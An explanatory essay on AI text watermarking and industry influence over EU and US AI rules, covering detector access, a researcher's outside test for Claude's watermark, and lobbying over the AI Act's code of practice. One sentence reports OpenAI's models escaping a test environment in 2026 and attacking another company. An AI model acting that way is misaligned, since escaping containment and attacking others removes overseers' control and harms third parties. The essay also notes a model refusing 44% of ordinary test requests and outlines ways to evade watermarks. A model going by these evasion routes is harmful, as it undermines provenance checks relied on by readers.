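A positive result also concerns only a text's wording, while teachers and editors usually want to know about its authorship. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, so marked text may contain somebody else's ideas. A translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, even if a novelist wrote the original. Light proofreading may leave too little signal to detect.

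### Who can check a mark

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released its text detector to the public. Anthropic's is in a private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some businesses that must check their own compliance. OpenAI is starting with researchers. Access is limited partly for security, since an evader with unlimited use of a detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. But readers who suspect that an article came from a chatbot have to ask someone else to check it. The code's list of people who should be able to verify content is broader than the group that can do so today.

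Outsiders also can't easily check whether a developer really marks its text. Desyatirikov tried to detect a watermark in Claude's text without the key. The test asked a model to write a sentence containing a chosen number and then pick one of four fruits. If a watermark makes each choice depend on the preceding words, changing the number should shift the preferred fruit in a consistent way. The test worked on an open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked, but ten versions of it found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says carries one.

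The watermark may still have been in use. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the same preceding words have already occurred, to avoid repeating its pattern. If the software also checks the user's request for those preceding words, a test that puts the number in the request turns the watermark off exactly where it is being measured. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on an open model but could not tell whether Claude works the same way.

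A redesigned test did find a large shift on Fable and almost none on two Claude models that had no stated watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered around certain numbers, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of about the same size. The official result was therefore inconclusive. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic added watermarks to the two comparison models and one of them developed a similar shift without refusing any requests.

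A regulator can easily confirm that a picture file contains signed metadata, because the standard is public. Rules on text watermarks are harder to enforce, because the regulator needs the developer's key or detector to confirm a watermark, and in practice has to trust the company's account of how often the detector errs. The regulator could rely less on the company by submitting its own mix of human and AI texts to the detector and recording the results, which does not require the key.

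### Which claims survived

The claim that a developer can watermark text without visibly harming it has held up, at least for SynthID-Text in chat. So has the claim that a detector with the key can recognise long, unedited watermarked text with very few false alarms. Both matter because most people who paste a chatbot's answer into a report aren't trying to defeat a watermark. For these users, watermarks work well on pictures, fairly well on long prose, and poorly on short messages, proofread text and computer code, whose exact wording is often fixed.

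Whether a watermark survives editing depends on how much is changed. Anthropic accepts that light edits will probably leave some of the watermark and that a complete rewrite will remove it. The claim that a watermark can withstand a determined attacker has failed for both text and images, and the theorem gives a general reason not to expect a fix. Metadata is lost much more easily, often without any attack, but when it survives, its signature is still the best evidence of origin.

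An even simpler option for a determined deceiver is to use a model that doesn't add a mark. The software that runs a model adds this kind of text watermark, so people who download an open model and run it themselves can leave that step out. Developers can instead train a model to produce the pattern on its own, but further training may weaken it. The rules for providers therefore work best on companies that keep control of their models, as do shutdown duties and user monitoring.

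Labels also do nothing about some of the worst uses of AI. A fake intimate picture humiliates the person in it even if a machine-readable mark identifies it as AI-generated. Since 2 December 2026, the day the grace period for older systems ended, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban also covers general image tools that foreseeably produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the penalty for a missing watermark.

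## Who supplied the expertise, and how far it shaped the rules

The EU made it a legal duty to mark AI-written text despite opposition from Microsoft and Google, which must now comply. In 2023 Microsoft asked European governments to limit the AI Act's transparency duties to images, sound and video, and Google wanted them to cover only deepfakes. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, published their position papers. But the Act also took a compute threshold and a list of dangers from documents that company staff had helped to write. AI companies clearly supplied much of the expertise behind the new rules, but it is harder to tell how often this led to rules that favoured them.

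### Staff, fellows and lobbyists

Companies reached lawmakers partly through research. Their staff helped write the July 2023 white paper on frontier regulation and the proposal for dangerous-capability evaluations. Some researchers then moved into government. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the white paper at OpenAI, joined Britain's new AI Safety Institute and became its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became head of AI safety at its American counterpart in 2024.

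People also moved the other way. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral from its founding and publicly attacked the AI Act's planned duties on foundation models. In 2026 the Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe as its envoy for industrial AI. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a campaigner who says Snabe owns AI company shares worth millions of euros. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has opened an inquiry into the appointment.

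Congress has few staff who understand AI, and outsiders pay for some of them. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of the foundation's officers sat on Anthropic's board.

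Horizon replied that it pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Blumenthal's office said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was working on licences. According to a press report reposted on the forum belfry.rip, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia financially supported another group of congressional AI fellows, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

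Ordinary lobbying was larger than any of this. In Washington, 120% more lobbyists worked on AI in 2023 than in 2022, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. These counts are good evidence of access, but they don't show what the officials did afterwards.

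In public consultations, by contrast, universities cited more sources than businesses did. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A business comment of average length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The paper tested the theory of information capture, in which companies swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, and found the reverse.

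Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies, so a company can leave the research to its association. Citations also measure only what people put on the public record, where companies have the least need to persuade officials because they can meet them in private. Still, the study undermines the claim that only industry had evidence to offer.

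### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The clearest document is a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo obtained it for TIME through freedom of information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company also described its safety measures at length and called them industry-leading.

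OpenAI also asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or pictures that people could mistake for human work. The Parliament's June 2023 text did not include the amendment. OpenAI wanted exceptions for harmless uses in schools and offices, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check, and a later draft contained a similar exemption. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, concluded, "They got what they asked for."

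The result closely matched OpenAI's request, but Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same, and there were good reasons to agree. A rule that treated every chatbot as high-risk would have put a recipe generator under the same duties as hiring software. OpenAI said policymakers had asked it to write. Its success was temporary, because the December 2023 deal imposed binding duties on the developers of the largest models.

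The white paper is more damaging to OpenAI's public position. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to require licences for future models above some level of ability. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had privately asked European officials for lighter duties on products already on sale. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but together they would have placed the burden on products that did not yet exist.

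### Who drafted the European code

The AI Act left many details to the code of practice for general-purpose models, and much of the later argument was about access to the code's drafters. Thirteen independent experts led the work from September 2024, and about 1,000 people could comment. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the group LobbyControl, found that 15 American companies made up nearly half the invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to sources, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations submitted questions in advance and reacted with emojis. They got their own workshop only after the third draft.

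A Commission spokesman denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can have few votes in a large meeting and a lot of time in a small one. There is a reasonable case for special workshops, because developers know best whether a proposed test is possible, but it doesn't explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes.

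In May 2025, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked an aide to the EU's technology commissioner to keep the code "as simple as possible", according to published minutes reported in *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* (Kroet, 2025). Google and Microsoft had earlier submitted papers, in identical wording, asking the drafters to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk. The third draft did so, and also replaced a duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems with one to "make reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

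ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament protested that drafts of the code were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had passed. Google later signed the final code and wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the code had moved closer to Europe's economic goals since the first version, though the company still had concerns.

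### Capture, scarcity or joint production

Three explanations can account for this record, and each has a serious case.

The best-known theory is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. That definition covers weak rules as well as rules that keep out competitors. In the strongest version of the argument, companies don't need to bribe anyone, because they can propose their existing practices as the standard. Lawmakers adopt those practices and feel that they have acted, and the companies carry on as before while smaller rivals have to catch up.

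In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 groups or individuals with expertise in AI policy. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed using rules against competitors. Most also thought that regulatory capture had not yet happened.

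The study gives a good picture of what informed outsiders worried about, but it can't measure influence, because the sample is small, the table may have prompted some of the answers, and nobody was yet enforcing any general-purpose AI rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three AI summits, and found 249 cases of capture patterns. The most common patterns included the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Several companies made that claim about the AI Act and still lost, so the number of such claims is weak evidence of who won.

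A less sinister explanation is that expertise was scarce. Only a few companies had trained the largest models in 2023, and no government could test one. Legislators with deadlines needed definitions, and the developers and their associates had them ready. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that officials who recognise their own ignorance ask people who know more, but warns that the dominant companies have interests of their own. On this account, without company expertise the laws would have come later or been worse. A drafting process can also exclude people without anyone intending it. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the code's drafting as inclusive but found that its speed and technical demands kept people out.

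The third explanation is joint production. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" in 1992 for a network of experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of proof and policy aims, and whom governments consult when they are uncertain. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argues that societies produce knowledge and political order together, so officials help define risks and experts help define duties. The small AI safety community fits Haas's description well. Its members moved between companies, think tanks and government, cited one another and often agreed about which dangers mattered before any official asked.

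### Testing the explanations

If the main cause is capture, we would expect lawmakers to adopt what large developers want and drop what those developers oppose. If it is scarcity, lawmakers would take whatever is ready to use, including its mistakes, and refuse ideas that nobody can put into practice. If it is joint production, officials would rework borrowed ideas to suit their own laws, so the same concept would take different forms in different places.

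These seven disputes are a selection, but they include wins and losses for the companies.

| Proposal | What companies wanted | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier models | OpenAI's chief executive asked for them; an Anthropic co-founder objected | Congress did not enact them |
| Checks on cloud customers | Microsoft proposed them | Washington never finished its rule; California's version fell with SB 1047 |
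| Duties on uses of AI, not on models | IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for this | The EU imposed duties on models |
| Marks on AI-written text | Google and Microsoft wanted text left out | The EU included it |
| Public summaries of training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed disclosure rules | The EU required them |
| Testing by independent experts | Microsoft wanted the reference removed | The AI Act lets company staff do the tests |
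| Discrimination as a mandatory risk | Google and Microsoft wanted it optional | The EU code's drafters made it optional |

Regulatory capture does not explain the main outcomes well. Most critics who raised it in 2023 were thinking of licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the companies that could afford to comply. In April 2023, a researcher at the think tank RAND sent a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research the same month. Licensing failed even though it had money, fellows and a famous chief executive behind it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, although large ones have often used existing rules to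 their advantage.

The capture theory can be tested only if its defenders specify in advance which company wanted what. They can fairly reply that most companies preferred no licences at all, so the failure of licensing was a win for industry. But if both adopting and rejecting licences count as capture, no outcome could disprove the theory, and it explains little. The disputes over text marks and training data do allow a test, because Google and Microsoft lost after putting their wishes in writing.

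The theory fits the details much better. Companies lost their largest fights over the statute, where elected politicians argued in public, but won several smaller ones over the code, which few outsiders could follow closely. The strongest evidence is the discrimination case. In 2023, Google and Microsoft promised the White House that they would red-team for bias. By early 2025 they wanted the equivalent European duty to be optional, and the next draft made it optional.

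Even in that case, a drafter might have moved the item without reading either company's paper, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most capable models, and small models can discriminate too. The final code also tightened one of the points Microsoft had won in the Act by generally requiring outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Tran and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, caution that a match between a company's request and a rule is not enough to prove capture.

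A shortage of expertise in government best explains the early borrowing. The American order used the white paper's example of 10²⁶ operations but left out the formula meant to keep it current, as one would expect from officials who needed a number and couldn't derive their own. The shortage also helps explain why licensing failed and reporting didn't, since officials could collect reports before anyone knew how to judge a model. Governments lacked staff with time to compare ideas more than they lacked ideas. Usable alternatives existed, including Hacker's proposal for a lower European threshold and Hooker's for a broader index, but neither prevailed.

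Joint production accounts for the changes that officials made along the way. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the Act's treatment of general-purpose models through several Council presidencies. Slovenia's 2021 draft left these models out, France's 2022 draft included them, and the final deal borrowed elements from the EU's laws on online platforms, which already used the term "systemic risk". Washington addressed similar dangers with a reporting duty, and California with a duty to publish a framework. This explanation is weak because it fits almost any outcome. It describes how an idea changes after officials pick it up, but not why they choose one idea over another.

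None of these tests can detect successful agenda-setting, the channel that worried Wei's interviewees most, because proposals that nobody makes do not appear in a table of disputes. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, said that attention to text and image generators let military, police and surveillance uses go ignored.

### Cohere and the open-source developers

The companies disagreed with one another. Hooker of Cohere, a co-author of the white paper, later attacked compute thresholds, and Howard of fast.ai opposed licences. Cohere and the open-source developers had their own interest in opposing such rules, because rules based on model size or control of the weights burden them more than they burden a company that sells access to a closed model. Still, Hooker's complaint that the threshold numbers had no scientific basis was largely correct.

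Their influence was uneven. California and the EU both kept the thresholds despite Hooker's objections. But the AI Act gave open-source developers lighter documentation duties, and the American government declined to restrict open weights. One of Wei's interviewees cited attempts to widen the open-source exemption as an example of industry weakening the law, though university researchers who rely on open models would call the exemption a protection for science.

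Wei and colleagues also observe that some companies accuse others of capture when it suits them, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes most AI regulation. An accusation from such a firm is poor evidence on its own, even if it is correct. In Brussels, organised writers and publishers pressed as hard for stricter copyright terms as developers did for looser ones.

### What was easy to measure

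Lawmakers favoured measurable criteria, such as training compute, training cost and yearly revenue, when they decided whom to regulate. Lawyers can determine whether a developer meets these criteria without arguing about danger. However, the link between compute and danger was the weakest step in the case for thresholds, and revenue is even less related to what a model can do. The preference is understandable, since vague thresholds invite lawsuits, but it leaves these laws much clearer about who must comply than about how much risk is acceptable.

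The pattern does not hold for the duties themselves. The code made it mandatory to assess the risk of loss of control, which is very hard to measure. Energy use is among the easiest things to measure, and the AI Act requires developers to document it, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. Google, Microsoft and Meta had objected to environmental reporting. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into the alleged discrepancy on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

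The drafters also relied on more than the evidence of harm. By 2025 there was documented evidence that biased algorithms had led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia, though these were not general-purpose models. The case for loss of control then rested mostly on laboratory tests and argument. In 2023 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, dismissed the focus on catastrophe as "speculative science fiction". That judgement is now out of date, since OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in 2026 and attacked another company. The drafters were right to keep loss of control on the list, but that does not justify making discrimination an optional item.

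### Building expertise outside the companies

If the main problem was a shortage of expertise, it should ease as governments hire. Britain and the United States now have public testing institutes, and since June 2026 the EU's AI Office has had a scientific panel whose members serve in a personal capacity. The panel advises on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and can alert the office to systemic risks. It held a special meeting with the commissioner responsible on 9 October, before helping with the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

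The panel is independent of the companies, but it comes partly from the same network of experts. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, which wanted the compute threshold set at 10²⁴. Its first topics are close to the code's four mandatory dangers, with "socio-technical risks" added to manipulation. Independent scientists may have looked at the evidence and reached the same conclusions, or they may already have shared the code's assumptions. The AI Act's separate advisory forum has a broader membership. In November it elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company, Uuk reports.

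Technical standards may recreate the same problem, because companies supply many of the people who write them. The EU Ombudsman has an open inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency in AI standard-setting, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

Academics have argued over what evidence-based policy means. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues favoured disclosure laws that would generate evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before any regulation favours the companies, because they hold most of the data and can delay a rule by not sharing it. Tran and colleagues report that in the consultations, businesses that call for evidence-based policy cite less evidence than universities and campaign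 groups do.

Both sides want early laws that produce information, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and both would delay stricter requirements until somebody can justify them. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof until then. Casper and his co-authors have the stronger argument where a company could easily produce the missing evidence and hasn't. Their argument is weaker where nobody has the evidence yet, as was true of how much AI helped novices in a biology laboratory before the 2025 trial.

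Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government and civil society, and funding for AI research that doesn't come from industry. Both are expensive, and neither would give outsiders access to developers' training logs and internal test results. For that, a regulator needs a legal right to demand the records as well as people who can understand them. The EU has given its AI Office that right, and the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic are the first material on which its staff and the new panel can test it.
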